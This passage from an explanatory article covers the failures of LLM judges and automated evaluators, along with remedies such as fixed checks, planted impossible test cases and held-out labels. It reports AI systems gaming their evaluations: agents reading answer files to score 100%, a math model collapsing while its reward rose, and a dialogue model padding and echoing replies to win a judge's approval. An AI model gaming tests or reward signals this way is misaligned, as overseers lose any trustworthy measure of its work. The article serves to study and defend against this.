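In another case, a data-processing bug labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system had correctly reported the missing clauses, but this contradicted the label, so the optimizer treated the report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A hotel chatbot's prompt could lose its pet-charge rule the same way if someone mislabelled a few test conversations.

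Wahi's remedy is to let fixed checks overrule the judge. Before a change takes effect, ordinary code checks that it is small enough, that the prompt still works and that the output format is the same. An LLM reviewer can reject a change that passes these checks, but it can't approve one that fails. The system then reruns the tests and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. The equivalent for a live reply is to reject it if it quotes a price that differs from the one in the database, however well it scores on everything else.

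Over about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that the LLM reviewer approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that the reviewer alone was not enough. The evidence that the fixed checks helped is weaker, because Wahi did not run the same system without them. The 13 also include the blank rubric, which Wahi says only a human audit caught.

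A test set of 47 contracts happened to include a case with an absurd expected answer that no honest analysis would produce. In early tests, some agents had access to files containing the expected answers and scored 100%, including on this case. Without that access, the score was 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

All these failures come from document review and software assessment, and Wahi notes that open-ended dialogue is untested. But task-specific dialogue systems have similar parts, including prompts that developers tune automatically and code that fills in missing scores.

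### Training on the evaluator's score

Training tests an evaluator harder than a short revision loop does, because the generator can learn from thousands of scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The reward was based on the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. At first this worked almost as well as training with the correct answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

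When the researchers kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled with repeated answers and unsupported claims that the answer had to be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it had 1%. A hotel that trains its assistant could provide such answers by having staff work out the correct price or booking for a small share of the training conversations.

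In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found reward hacking in conversation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. In one approach, an LLM judge compared the model's reply with the person's real reply and rewarded similar meaning and complete information. In the other, they trained the model to make the real replies more probable. Two annotators then chose between the model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

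| Training | Model's wins against the real reply |
|---|---|
| None | 36.50% |
| Judge's score | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning before the reply | 0% |
| Real replies | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning before the reply | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, and rose further when the model reasoned before replying. But the model had learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other person had just said, ask needless questions and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues tried filtering out some of these tricks and adding a reward based on length, but the model found others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

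The judge in this experiment had the real reply in every case, so a reference answer doesn't always prevent reward hacking. Judging how similar two replies were left more room for error than comparing two numbers, as the evaluator could in the mathematics experiment. Training on real replies avoided the need for a judge, and annotators liked the results about as much as the real replies. For a customer-service assistant, this approach depends on having logs of good human replies, since the model will also learn to imitate bad ones.

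### Labels kept out of the loop

Human labels can show whether a higher score reflects better replies, but only if the system wasn't tuned on them. Wahi tuned the software judge's prompt on 15 directories until its scores exactly matched the labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from the labels themselves, because senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest.

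A developer can avoid this mistake by setting some labelled conversations aside at the start. In Wahi's largest test, the system tuned its prompt on 81 cases, and the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on those and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are encouraging, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. The optimizer received no details of the held-out cases, because it could otherwise have tuned the prompt to them.

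Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removes the average bias from the reported gain. A single estimate is still typically off by about 6 percentage points, so it can expose a false gain of 20 points but not one of 3.

Tuning a judge to score subjective qualities takes more labels. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built at Alibaba that scores how human-like a chatbot's replies are. It gives 0 to any reply with a fatal fault, such as an invented fact or unsafe advice. The team tuned the judge's rubrics on 200 replies that three experts had scored unanimously, and the judge matched the experts on 86.0% of those same replies.

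For a separate test, the experts labelled 712 replies to 178 new conversations, and they all agreed on only 51.1% of the replies. At that rate, a business would have to label about 125 replies to get 64 on which the experts all agreed.
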